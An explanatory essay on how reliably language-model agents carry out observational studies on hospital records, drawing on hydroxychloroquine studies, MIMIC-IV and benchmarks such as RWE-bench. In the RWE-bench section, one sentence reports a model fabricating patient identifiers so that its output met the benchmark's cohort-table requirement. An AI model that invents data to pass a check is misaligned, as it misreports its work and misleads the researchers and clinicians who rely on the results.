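# Can language-model agents be trusted to run statistical analyses on clinical data?

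## Observational studies on health records and what an agent does in them

In an observational study, researchers analyse what happened to people without assigning their treatment. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so the treated and untreated groups differ at the start only by luck. When doctors choose who gets a drug, the groups may differ because of the doctors' reasons, which the analyst has to account for. Trials can be expensive or impractical, so researchers also compare treatments using electronic health records (EHRs), the patient data that hospitals already store in the course of care.

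An observational study on health records usually requires clinicians, data engineers and statisticians to work together. Language-model agents can now attempt one with little human help. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, writing and running code and reading the results. Given a research question and a hospital database, it can select the patients, fit a statistical model and write the report. Judging that report requires some knowledge of what such a study involves.

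### One question, from start to finish

In the spring of 2020, hospitals in many countries gave hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, to patients with COVID-19. In *The association of treatment with hydroxychloroquine and hospital mortality in COVID-19 patients*, Ayerbe, Risco-Risco and Ayis (2020) used the records of 2,075 patients at 17 Spanish hospitals, all run by one private company, to investigate whether the drug reduced deaths.

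An analyst first has to turn a question like that into an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. "Does it lower deaths?" doesn't specify which patients, compared with what, or dead by when. One possible estimand is the difference between the share of eligible patients who would be dead 28 days after admission if all of them had received the drug on arrival and the share if none had. Ayerbe and colleagues, who did not state an estimand in that form, compared patients by whether they had died by the end of data collection, when the median follow-up was 8 days and 240 patients were still in hospital.

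A statistical analysis plan then fixes the cohort (the patients who meet the study's entry rules), the variables and the models before anyone runs the analysis, so that nobody can choose them based on the results. *Hydroxychloroquine and tocilizumab therapy in COVID-19 patients* (Ip, Berry and colleagues, 2020), which studied the same drug in a 13-hospital network in New Jersey, was published with its plan. Its cohort was 2,512 hospitalized patients who had tested positive for the virus. The study excluded pregnant women, participants in trials, and anyone who died on the first day or went home within 24 hours.

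The analyst next has to turn each patient's record into variables, such as whether the patient was treated, whether they died, and their age, sex and oxygen saturation on admission. Some of these variables are included to adjust for confounders, which are common causes of treatment and outcome that distort the comparison if the statistical model leaves them out. The analyst also has to set time zero, the moment when follow-up starts.

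In the Spanish data, 237 of 1,857 treated patients died, as did 49 of 162 untreated patients. The odds of death are the number who died divided by the number who survived, which gives 237/1,620, or 0.146, for the treated and 49/113, or 0.434, for the untreated. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.34. The risks of death were 12.8% and 30.2%, a ratio of 0.42, so the odds ratio does not mean that treated patients were two-thirds less likely to die. But the untreated patients were on average six years older, so Ayerbe and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates an odds ratio while holding other variables fixed. Adjusting for age and sex raised the odds ratio to 0.44.

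The 95% confidence interval around that figure was 0.29 to 0.67. If a team could repeat the study many times and compute the interval the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value, provided the model was right. That condition matters because the interval accounts only for chance and does not get wider when a confounder is missing.

The p-value is easiest to explain with a trial. The literature review *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports that in RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, 27.0% of patients on hydroxychloroquine and 25.0% of those on usual care died within 28 days, with a p-value of 0.15. This means that if the drug made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance in about 15 of every 100 such trials. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

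Logistic regression uses whether each patient died but ignores when. Ip and colleagues used the timing as well. They estimated 30-day mortality from Kaplan–Meier curves, which show the share of patients still alive on each day and drop patients from the count once their follow-up ends. Mortality was 25% on hydroxychloroquine alone and 20% among patients who received neither it nor the antibiotic azithromycin. They also used a Cox model, which compares the rates of death in two groups while adjusting for other variables, and assumes that the ratio between the rates, called the hazard ratio, stays the same throughout follow-up. Ip and colleagues first estimated each patient's probability of getting hydroxychloroquine from age, sex and existing illnesses, then adjusted the comparison for five bands of that probability. The hazard ratio was 0.99 (0.80 to 1.22), so treated patients died at practically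 the same rate as comparable untreated ones.

The last stage is the written conclusion. Ayerbe and colleagues called for randomised trials but also wrote that the drug's "use could be considered in clinical settings". Ip and colleagues, who studied the same drug in the same months with the same kind of data, reported no survival benefit and urged caution until trial results were available.

### Why health records are hard to analyse

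Hospitals built their record systems for patient care and billing, and only later used them for research. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* notes that missing values in these systems frequently outnumber observed ones. In the Spanish study, only 291 of the 2,075 patients had an oxygen reading on admission. Among those 291, 40% of the patients with saturation below 90% died, compared with 11% of the rest. The model put everyone else in a "missing" category, so it could adjust for oxygen saturation in only about one patient in seven. Ayerbe and colleagues got consistent results when they reran the analysis without the incomplete records, but this could not show how ill the patients without readings were.

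Values are also not missing at random, because staff measure things when they are worried. Hospitals draw most routine blood samples in the early morning, and a sample at an odd hour often means that the patient looked unwell. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* cites evidence that the time of day a test is ordered predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar pattern in 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Severely ill patients, in class 4 of the anaesthetists' health scale, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients in class 1. An analyst who keeps only patients with plenty of data therefore ends up with a sicker cohort. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports that testing also becomes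 more frequent as cancer gets worse.

Health records also omit some diagnoses. *Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data* covers patients at one academic health system whose blood pressure readings were high at least twice, at least 30 days apart. Of these patients, 39.8% had no diagnosis of high blood pressure on record. For diabetes, the share was 5.2%. A missing diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that a patient does not have the disease, and how weak depends on the disease. But a database column needs a value, so Ip and colleagues, like most teams, entered an illness as absent if the record did not list it.

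Recorded diagnoses also have problems, since many are billing codes. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* gives the example of a twin pregnancy, for which one doctor may choose a specific code and another may not bother. A small number of such errors can matter a good deal. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared a simple extraction from the records with a hand-checked reference in a pneumonia study. The two were close overall, but errors on a minority of cases shifted measured mortality substantially.

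### MIMIC-IV and OMOP

Most hospitals cannot share their records, so much of the research on agents uses one public database, MIMIC-IV. It holds de-identified records of emergency and intensive-care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The current version covers 364,627 people, 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 intensive-care stays between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). In an earlier version, 11.6% of intensive-care stays ended with the patient dying in hospital.

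Anyone who has not read the database's documentation can misinterpret its data. Its makers reorganised the tables but deliberately left the data uncleaned. To protect privacy, they moved each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200. Intervals within one patient's record remain correct, but two patients admitted in "2130" may have been in hospital years apart. They also removed any date of death more than a year after a patient's last discharge, so code that treats a blank date as survival at five years will run without an error but give a wrong answer. In a drug study, the meaning of "received the drug" depends on which table is used. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, explain that one table lists the drugs doctors prescribed and another lists those nurses scanned at the bedside, and that the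 hospital introduced the scanning only between 2014 and 2016.

Each hospital's database has its own schema, meaning its tables, their columns and the keys that link them. Hospitals can convert their records to a common data model, which is a shared schema and vocabulary, so that one query can run at many sites. The main one is OMOP (the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership model), and the networks that use it cover nearly one billion patients in 83 countries, according to *FastOMOP* (2026). Even so, *FastOMOP* describes studies on OMOP data as manual, custom work that requires a rare mix of skills.

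Conversion also has limits. Drawing on their experience at the Mayo Clinic, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *VirtualTrialHarness* that a hospital may not have mapped every source a study needs, and that sites still differ in how they link records and interpret events. The basic part of the Mayo Clinic's record system alone has more than 150 tables and 2,000 documented fields. An agent that does well on MIMIC-IV has done so on a far tidier database.

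### What the agent does

An agent chooses which tables, cut-offs and patients to use, and runs the analysis itself. A chatbot suggests code, but its user runs it, sees the error message or the strange number, and decides what to do next. Fixed statistical software such as Stata, which the Spanish team used, executes the commands it receives and makes none of these choices. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes what agents add as the ability to turn clinical questions into operations that a computer can run on the records.

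Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?*, built a test called RWE-bench by taking 162 published studies on MIMIC-IV and removing the results. The agent receives the study protocol, a live copy of the database and a workspace for R, a statistical programming language, with a script that opens the database connection. It has up to 100 steps and two hours, and in each step it can write code, run it and read the output. Before it answers any question about the results, it must save a table of the patients it selected.

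Applied to the hydroxychloroquine question, the division of labour would look like this.

| Stage | What the agent does | A choice it faces |
|---|---|---|
| Question and estimand | Reads the request and settles what it leaves open | Death in hospital, or death within 28 days? |
| Analysis plan | Writes the plan, or follows one a human supplies | Which confounders go into the model? |
| Cohort | Searches the schema and queries the database | Does a second admission count as a new patient? |
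| Variables | Matches each variable to tables, codes and cut-offs | Is a prescription enough, or only a dose given? |
| Model | Writes statistical code, reads the errors, tries again | Logistic regression or a Cox model? |
| Results | Collects estimates into tables and figures | Which of several models comes first? |
| Conclusion | Drafts the text | "Lowers deaths", or "treated patients died less often"? |

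Protocols leave many of these choices open. *ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls the automation of such studies brittle because start dates, follow-up windows and whether a row stands for a patient or an event are often only implicit in the data. In one RWE-bench study of patients with an irregular heartbeat, the protocol excluded "malignant cancer". Some models removed people whose record had a code for a past breast cancer and others kept them, so the cohorts differed even though either reading is defensible.

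Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2026), in *Why can’t epidemiology be automated (yet)?*, watched an agent go through most of these stages on simulated data. One question was whether birthweight predicts adult body mass index. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1, wrote a plan, calculated the index, removed implausible values, ran a regression and interpreted it. But it dropped everyone under 1.2 metres tall rather than everyone under 1 metre, and on a second question it assumed what the codes for sex meant. A chatbot user would at least have had the line containing "1.2" on the screen before running it, whereas with an agent somebody has to go and look for it.

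An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions, memory and checks (some papers call it a scaffold). On RWE-bench, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 30.9% of tasks in one harness, 10.3% in a second and 1.2% in a third. In the third, it often ended the run early by submitting its first answer and asking the user whether to continue, which is reasonable in a chatbot but useless in an agent. A success rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model and harness, and a hospital that changes either one has a new system to test.

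### Three things "trust" could mean

Code that runs can still produce an incorrect analysis. Li and colleagues tested VirtualTrialHarness, their own harness, against others on a synthetic database of 1,024 tables. An adapted version of HealthFlow, an existing agent system, produced code that ran in 41 of 48 attempts, but all the required cohort tables were correct in only one. In 23 of the attempts that ran, it returned an empty cohort although the correct one contained patients. VirtualTrialHarness produced code that ran in 46 attempts and was fully correct in 44. Li and colleagues adapted HealthFlow themselves, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the gap between running and being correct does not depend on the ranking. An empty cohort is easy to notice, unlike a silent error, which produces a plausible result and no error message.

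Verification means checking whether the analysis followed the plan and used the right patients, variables and model, while validation means checking whether the answer is right. A study can pass verification completely and still fail validation, as happened with hydroxychloroquine.

Nothing in the Spanish team's paper gives reason to doubt that their code did what the methods section describes. They fitted four models, adding oxygen saturation and temperature, then other drugs, then date of admission. The odds ratio for death stayed between 0.39 and 0.45, with p-values below 0.001, and Ayerbe and colleagues took this consistency as support for a real benefit. Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, then pooled 26 randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine with 10,012 patients. The combined odds ratio for death was 1.11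 (1.02 to 1.20), slightly worse than no treatment. The comparison is imperfect because the two largest trials used higher doses than the Spanish hospitals. Even so, it is very hard to believe that a drug that cut the odds of death by more than half in Spain would show no benefit across the trials. It is more likely that the treated patients differed from the untreated in ways the four models did not account for.

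This affects how to read agents' test scores. RWE-bench counts an effect estimate as correct when it matches the published one in direction and statistical significance. That is a sensible way to check whether an agent can carry out a protocol, but the same rule would count an agent as correct if it faithfully repeated the Spanish analysis and reported an odds ratio of 0.44.

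## How often agents complete a whole study correctly

The first systems that turned a dataset into a finished paper worked on data that people had already cleaned and described. Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony presented one of them, data-to-paper, in *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (2024). In about an hour, the system takes ChatGPT models through 17 steps, from exploring the data and choosing a hypothesis to writing the code, the tables and the text. Fixed rules check the output of each step, and at some steps a second copy of the model also reviews it.

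Ifargan and colleagues first let the system choose its own questions. It wrote five papers from a table of 253,680 responses to a US health survey, and five from a record of Twitter interactions between members of Congress. The researchers checked the papers by hand and found no major error in eight of the ten. In one of the other two, the statistics were sound but the text included conclusions that the data could not support.

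They then gave it two published studies to reproduce. Both had appeared after the models' training data ended, so the findings could not have been in that data. One asked whether a policy change in a neonatal intensive care unit had altered treatment and outcomes. All ten attempts reproduced the analysis, though two misinterpreted it. The other compared ways of predicting how deep to place a child's breathing tube, and nine in ten attempts to reproduce it failed. When the team used the same data and nearly the same goal but asked for fewer prediction models, only 10 to 20% failed.

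For simple goals on simple data, 80 to 90% of the system's papers had no major errors, which is the figure usually quoted from this work. On a dataset of infections among health workers, which came in two files with uneven follow-up, the system merged the files incorrectly or distorted the time intervals. It produced a correct paper when a human added about 15 short comments during the run.

Bann and colleagues also asked several language models to write a complete paper on their birthweight question. They had simulated the data so that the association ran in opposite directions in men and women. An analysis that only adjusts for sex combines the two associations and can miss both. The prompt asked for that adjustment, but the best paper, by OpenAI's o3 model, still found the difference. It also appeared to meet STROBE, the usual checklist for reporting observational studies. The papers'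 weaknesses included incorrect references and missing results. There were too few papers to estimate a failure rate.

In *Agentic AI for Clinical Outcomes Research, Population Health Management Analyses*, Frisch, Fronstin and Zema (2026) had a commercial platform, HealthVerity eXOs, estimate how common six conditions are, using real US insurance claims for 38.4 million people with at least a year of continuous coverage. A programmer who did not know that an agent had written the code reviewed it and repeated the analyses by conventional means. The two sets of rates differed by at most 1.0 per 100,000 people, a very small difference relative to, for example, the Parkinson's disease rate of 333.8 per 100,000. The platform took 40 to 90 minutes per condition, compared with at least 20 hours for an experienced programmer.

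But the platform paused for approval at four points in each analysis, and the reviewers changed its plans eight times. In two cases, it had planned to calculate rates by age and by sex separately, although the question specified sex within each age group and was worded the same way for all six conditions. In two more, it had planned to calculate each year's rate separately for a lifelong condition, so a patient identified in one year would not have counted in the next. Other changes were matters of preference, such as whether a 45-day gap in coverage still counts as continuous.

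The agent therefore achieved this close agreement under expert supervision. Wu (2026) reports a similar division of labour on an eye-disease dataset, where agents drafted plans reliably but experts had to check cohort limits and formulas. The six questions were also purely descriptive, so nobody had to choose confounders. An independent replication would also help, because *Application of the ELEVATE-GENAI Framework to an AI Agentic System*, by Berliner, Santos and Fronstin, lists HealthVerity as Fronstin's affiliation.

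### RWE-bench

RWE-bench is much harder, because the agent starts from the raw hospital database and most of the studies estimate an association or an effect. Li and colleagues built it from a PubMed search that found 1,374 articles. They kept the 165 that were open-access, single-centre studies with a standard observational design and used version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV, then dropped three that had no usable statistical result.

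The team turned each of the remaining 162 articles into a protocol and a set of hidden results. The protocol consists of a summary of the introduction and the text of the methods section, from which the team removed anything that gave away a finding. For the hidden results, a language model picked out the sentences in the abstract that contained numerical results, and each number became a blank for the agent to fill in.

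Before each main result, the agent must answer a multiple-choice question about the finding in words, such as whether patients with low blood albumin died more often, less often or neither. It has one attempt at each question and sees the blanks only if it answers correctly. To check whether the protocol gave away the answers, Li and colleagues twice asked a language model to fill in the blanks from the protocol alone, and edited the protocol where necessary.

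A task counts as a success if the agent answers every multiple-choice question correctly and matches every effect estimate and p-value, but its patient counts do not have to match. The team ran each task three times and averaged the results. They tested six models, though not every model in every harness.

| Model | MLAB | OpenHands | RWEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.1% | 35.0% | 39.9% |
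| o4-mini | not tested | not tested | 35.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.3% | 1.2% | 30.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | not tested | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | not tested | not tested | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | not tested | not tested | 6.2% |

MLAB requires the model to write a reflection, a plan and a fact check before each action. OpenHands is a general coding harness. Li and colleagues adapted RWEAgent from an older agent for health records and added a module that summarises the history once it gets long. GPT-4.1 kept stopping early in OpenHands, but in MLAB it used about 80 of its 100 steps on average. It finished only a third of the tasks there, often because the harness had cut its memory short and it had to work out the database connection again. Claude Sonnet 4's results varied by only 9 points across the three harnesses, so a weak harness does not hurt every model equally.

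The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 in RWEAgent, answered all the questions open to it in 99.4% of tasks, but in about three in five of those tasks at least one answer disagreed with the published paper. Weaker models tended to fail visibly. An exception was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the smallest model, which made up patient identifiers in 27 of its cohorts and so met the requirement to save a cohort table before answering.

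### What counts as a match

The rule for effect estimates is short. Suppose the published ratio is r, with a confidence interval, and the agent's ratio is r̂, with its own interval. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The agent matches if

(r̂ − 1)(r − 1) > 0

and if either both intervals contain 1 or neither does. The inequality holds when both ratios lie on the same side of 1, so it tests direction. The condition on the intervals tests statistical significance.

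Suppose a published hazard ratio is 0.80 (0.65 to 0.98), meaning a 20% lower death rate in the treated group. An agent that reports 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99) passes because its ratio is also below 1 and its interval also excludes 1, even though it found only a quarter of the published effect. Its interval is also suspiciously narrow. Intervals from a survival model narrow roughly with the square root of the number of deaths, so this one would require about 24 times as many deaths as the published one. Both analyses use the same database, so the agent has probably made a mistake, such as counting each row of a table as a separate patient.

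Another agent reports 0.81 (0.64 to 1.02). It has practically reproduced the study, and the small difference could come from a few patients who narrowly met or missed an entry rule, but it fails because its interval includes 1.

The rule also gives odd results for studies that found no clear effect. If the published ratio is 1.02 and the agent reports 0.98, both with wide intervals, the agent fails on direction even though neither result shows a clear effect. If the published ratio is exactly 1.00, the product is zero and no answer can pass. For p-values, the agent's value only has to be on the same side of 0.05 as the published one.

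Li and colleagues took the rule from earlier work comparing observational studies with trials, where agreement on direction and significance reasonably summarizes what a regulator would conclude. It is a crude test of whether an agent carried out a protocol, because it can pass a flawed analysis or fail a correct one, and the published success rates don't show which mistake is more common. A stricter score would also compare the size of the effect and the patients in the cohort. The team did screen samples from the cohorts with a second language model, and excluding those that failed lowered most success rates by only 2 to 3 points.

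### Why whole studies fail more often than single steps

A study is correct only if every step is correct. If a study has nine steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all nine right 39% of the time (0.9⁹). To get whole studies right 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right 98.8% of the time.

This helps to explain why the best RWE-bench agent scored 71% on multiple-choice questions, 60% on effect estimates and 56% on p-values, but succeeded in only 39.9% of tasks. In the 32 tasks with nine or more scored answers, the best success rate was 22.9%. The breathing-tube study shows the same pattern, since agents that had often failed often succeeded when they were asked for fewer models.

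In RWE-bench, however, right and wrong answers cluster in the same studies, so assuming independence greatly underestimates the success rate. An average task has about two scored answers of each kind. If they were independent, the best agent would succeed in about 0.71² × 0.60² × 0.56², or 6%, of tasks, but it did far better. The answers are linked because an effect estimate and its p-value usually come from the same statistical model, a wrong multiple-choice answer hides the blanks that follow it and, above all, a wrong cohort can make every number calculated from it wrong.

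A 40% success rate means that some studies come out entirely right and others go wrong early, not that the typical study is partly wrong. Checking the cohort before any modelling starts should therefore prevent more failures than an equally good check on the final table.

### How far to believe the 39.9%

RWE-bench grades agents against published papers, which can contain mistakes. If the original team coded a variable wrongly and the agent coded it properly, the agent may lose the point. Even a sound paper often leaves out details that the agent needs, as with the patients whose breast cancer was in the past. A careful statistician would surely score below 100% too, but Li and colleagues report no success rate for human analysts given the same protocols, so it is unclear how much of the 60% shortfall is due to the agents.

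Contamination, by contrast, can inflate the score. A benchmark is contaminated when its answers were in a model's training data. All 162 articles are open access and MIMIC-IV is one of the most heavily studied medical databases, so a model may have memorised a finding and pick the right option without analysing the data well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. Their leak test mainly protects against a careless protocol. Using only studies published after a model's training data ends, as Ifargan and colleagues did, protects better against contamination, but the set has to be replaced for every new model. A hospital can also test agents on its own unpublished studies.

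Guessing also raises scores a little. The multiple-choice questions have three or four options, and a model with general medical knowledge can often rule some out. For example, most readers could guess without a database that patients with low albumin die more often.

The models are also old. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 all date from 2025, and by December 2026 they were well behind the strongest systems. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of RWE-bench on later models. The 39.9% is best read as a measurement of 2025 models on a noisy test, not of what agents can do now.

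### Results on newer models

The closest thing to an update is *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark of 126 tasks that combine MIMIC-IV records with clinical notes, heart tracings, chest X-rays and heart ultrasound scans. Each task concerns a specific patient, often compared with a reference cohort, and the analyses range from describing an illness to estimating a treatment effect. The agent must submit its intermediate files and its answer, and a program compares both with a hidden reference analysis.

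The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol in the Codex harness, completed 86.4% of its runs. It gave the right final answer in 68 tasks (54.0%) and passed every check in 37 of those (29.4% of all tasks). The other 31 had a fault in the supporting files, which may have been as serious as using the wrong hospital stay or as minor as a badly formatted table. RWE-bench's success rate depends only on the answers, so it would have counted all 68 as successes.

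Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that had proved difficult, so an agent would probably do better on everyday analyses. For the same reason, the difference between 54.0% and 39.9% is not evidence of progress.

*M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tested only one part of a study, the calculation of derived variables. These variables, such as a severity score or the time of a suspected infection, are not stored in the database in the required form, so the analyst has to build them from many raw entries. Of the 28 tasks, 26 use MIMIC-IV. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 passed every check in 13 of 280 runs, and in 25 of 280 when they also received written guidance that clinicians had reviewed. With the same guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 25 to 37 of 280.

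Those pass rates understate how much of the output was correct. The reference tables have between 41,296 and 4.1 million rows, and some tasks require every value to match. The two GPT models scored 0.70 without guidance and 0.84 with it on a less strict measure, the average share of matching values per column. Most failed runs had the right rows but too many wrong values. The effect on a study depends on which patients have the wrong values. Errors spread evenly across both treatment groups often weaken an association, while errors concentrated in one group can create a false one.

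Contamination is a concern here too, because the reference code is public. Ill and colleagues disguised the names of tables and columns for GPT-5.4 Mini, and the guidance still gave 86% of its original benefit. They note that this tests only whether the model relies on familiar names, and that the model could still have memorised the code.

Agents get even small analytical tasks wrong quite often. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, followed 106 agents, built on nine generally available models, through 20 data tasks each. The answer was wrong or missing in 631 of 2,120 tasks (30%). An agent could check, for example, that body mass index was in valid units before calculating with it. Agents that had checked the data more often on earlier tasks made fewer mistakes on the next one. But the share of tasks with a check fell from 83% in the first ten to 68% in the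 last ten. The error rate hardly changed, from 31% to 29%, so there is no sign here that agents become much more reliable over a long series of tasks.

### Will better models be enough?

There is a good case that agents will come to complete whole studies correctly. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Many clinical analyses would take a skilled programmer less than 27 hours.

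On the medical benchmark ClinLens, GPT-5.6-Sol answered 54.0% of tasks correctly, while its sister model GPT-5.6-Luna answered 15.0% correctly in the same Codex harness. Luna completed every run, so nearly all of Sol's advantage came from getting more analyses right. Better models also benefit because gains at each step compound. If an agent's accuracy on each of nine independent steps rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of getting the whole study right rises from 39% to 91%.

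A clinical study needs an agent that succeeds far more than half the time. The more important doubt is that the argument relies on tasks with checkable answers. When a program can check an answer, developers can train a model against that check, and an agent can keep trying until its work passes. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the size of that improvement is harder to measure. How far the argument applies to clinical research depends on which parts of a study have answers that a program can check.

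Much of the work in a statistical analysis can be checked directly. An analyst can see whether the code runs, and a second program can refit a regression and compare the coefficients. If the plan defines the cohort exactly, another analyst can rebuild it and compare the two lists patient by patient. These parts resemble the software tasks on which models have improved quickly, and agents will likely become very good at them soon.

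Checks on derived variables are less conclusive, because the answer key is a convention. The reference code in M4Bench scores an organ with missing measurements as zero, the same as a healthy organ. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmark flagged this choice. An agent that matched the code perfectly would make the same choice, and its benchmark score would not reflect the problem.

An agent's accuracy also depends on what it has been told. On eight M4Bench tasks, a complete statement of the clinical rules raised the average match from 0.61 to 0.77. With the clinicians' guidance, which also gave the database's item codes, the average was 0.79, but this further gain could be chance. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from missing information. A better model may notice that information is missing and ask for it, but it cannot work out from the tables which of two defensible definitions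 a research team had in mind. The model's ability still matters, since a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, gained almost nothing from the guidance.

Other parts of a study have no known correct answer to check against when the agent does the work. For example, data in a hospital database can't confirm that the agent has adjusted for enough confounders. Randomised trials provided the answer in the hydroxychloroquine case, but researchers often use health records because no trial exists. A developer could instead train an agent to agree with published observational studies, but this would also reward it for reproducing their errors.

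I therefore expect progress to be uneven. Failed joins and miscounted patients should become less common, while the choice of comparison and confounders should improve more slowly and less visibly.

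## Finding the right tables, patients and dates

A schema error occurs when code uses a table, column, link or date that does not represent what the study plan means. For example, the plan may call for patients who received heparin, but the code selects patients whose doctors prescribed it. Most schema errors produce no error message, because database software can check that a query is well formed and that its columns exist, but not that they are the right columns for the study.

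### Five kinds of schema error

An invented field is a table or column that the model expects but the database lacks. In a pilot on general-purpose databases, *TRUST-SQL* (2026) traced 26.4% of a small model's failures to invented fields. These errors are the least dangerous because the query normally fails with a message that names the missing field. But as invented fields became rarer in the pilot, failures in which the model found the right tables but wrote the wrong logic rose from 268 to 330.

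Code can also use the wrong source. A hospital may keep separate records of the drugs ordered, dispensed and administered, and a study of a drug's effects usually needs the administration records. In MIMIC-IV, the prescriptions table gives the start and stop times that the doctor prescribed. But MIMIC's *prescriptions* page describes the drug column as a "free-text description of the medication administered", so an agent that relies on this description will treat every prescription as an administered dose.

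The table of bedside scans is closer to what such a study needs, but MIMIC's *emar* page lists "Not Given" among the possible entries, so a row doesn't always mean that the patient received a dose. The sources also disagree about when scanning was introduced. The *emar* page gives 2011–2013, while Johnson and colleagues give 2014 to 2016. Even an agent that reads all the documentation therefore can't be sure from which year onward a lack of scans means that a patient didn't receive the drug.

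An agent can retrieve the right records but read the wrong field. FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, lets a prescription either name the drug directly or point to a separate record that names it. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) gives an example in which an agent was asked how many famotidine prescriptions a patient had during their last hospital visit. The agent retrieved 77 prescription records but looked only for drugs named directly, so it answered 0 instead of 1.

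A wrong patient link attaches a record to the wrong person or the wrong stay. MIMIC-IV has one number for each patient and another for each hospital stay. If code joins laboratory results to stays using the patient number, and a patient has three stays, each stay gets the results from all three.

Code uses the wrong unit of analysis when it counts one kind of thing but the plan calls for another. According to MIMIC's *emar detail* page, a single dose usually takes up two rows, one for the dose due and one for the dose given, so counting rows doubles the number of doses. *ASCENT* (Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of mistake in an agent system at the drug company Bayer, where a query could count billing records instead of hospital stays.

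Finally, code can use the wrong time. MIMIC-IV's bedside table records when each dose was due, when the patient got it and when the nurse documented it. A dose given at 23:50 and documented at 00:10 falls on different days depending on the column. Agents also choose the wrong starting event. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), they often used a patient's first hospital visit when the question concerned the first visit for a particular diagnosis. In a treatment study, either error can move time zero and bias the comparison even when the cohort contains the right people.

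### How a join turns 20% mortality into 43%

Suppose a study has 100 patients, of whom 20 die. Staff test the sickest patients most often, so each patient who dies has 15 laboratory results and each survivor has 5. To analyse the results, an agent joins the patient table to the laboratory table. The join repeats each patient's row once for every result:

- Patients who died: 20 × 15 = 300 rows
- Survivors: 80 × 5 = 400 rows

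If the agent calculates mortality from the joined table, it gets 300/700, or 43%, instead of 20%. No error message appears, and 43% is believable for very ill patients.

More generally, let p be the true mortality and let patients who die have k times as many rows as survivors. Counting rows then gives a mortality of

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.20 and k = 3, this is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. If k is 1, the mortality estimate is correct, but the confidence interval is still too narrow because the software treats 700 rows as 700 patients.

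The mistake is harder to see in a comparison of treatments. Suppose 12 of the 50 patients who received a drug died, compared with 8 of the 50 who did not receive it. The odds ratio is 1.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 4.49, so there is no clear effect. After the join, the treated group has 180 rows for deaths and 190 for survivors, and the untreated group has 120 and 210. The odds ratio is still 1.66, because the join has tripled the odds in both groups. But the interval is now 1.22 to 2.24, and the drug appears significantly harmful. A reviewer who knew roughly what odds ratio to expect would find nothing wrong with the estimate. If k differs between the treatment groups, for example because doctors monitor patients on the drug more closely, the odds ratio changes too.

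The fix is to reduce the laboratory table to one row per patient before joining, then check that the result has 100 rows. An agent can do this in a couple of lines of code. But the agents that Jiang and Colditz followed made such checks less often as their work went on, so it is safer for the harness to run the check every time.

### How often agents make these errors

No benchmark measures schema errors alone, but several give an idea of how common they are. *EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,915 questions about MIMIC-IV with known answers. Kimi-K2.5, one of the two best models, correctly answered 85% of questions about a single patient but only 40% of questions about groups of patients. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 69% and 25%, respectively. Questions about groups, which make up almost all of a cohort study, are harder for several reasons, including that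 the agent has to link and count records correctly for every patient.

*Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) reviews 60 queries written by GPT-5-mini. Mistakes in cohort definitions and codes made up 54% of the errors. Typically, the model replaced a specified diagnosis code with a keyword search or loosened a join, which made the cohort too broad. Another 14% were aggregation errors, such as a wrong denominator. Hints about the schema raised the share of queries with correct results by only 3 to 10 percentage points.

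In the most recent study, Ziletti and colleagues at Bayer wrote about 150 questions that each contain one known trap. One question asks for patients with blood glucose above 250 mg/dL in a database that records glucose in mixed units, so a query that applies the threshold to the raw numbers misclassifies people. A fixed pipeline, which writes and runs a query without revising it, avoided the trap in about half the questions. The best agents, which used Claude Sonnet 5 and could inspect the data and revise their queries, avoided it in 83 to 84%. Language models graded the answers. Each question tests for only one trap, so the share of fully correct analyses would be lower.

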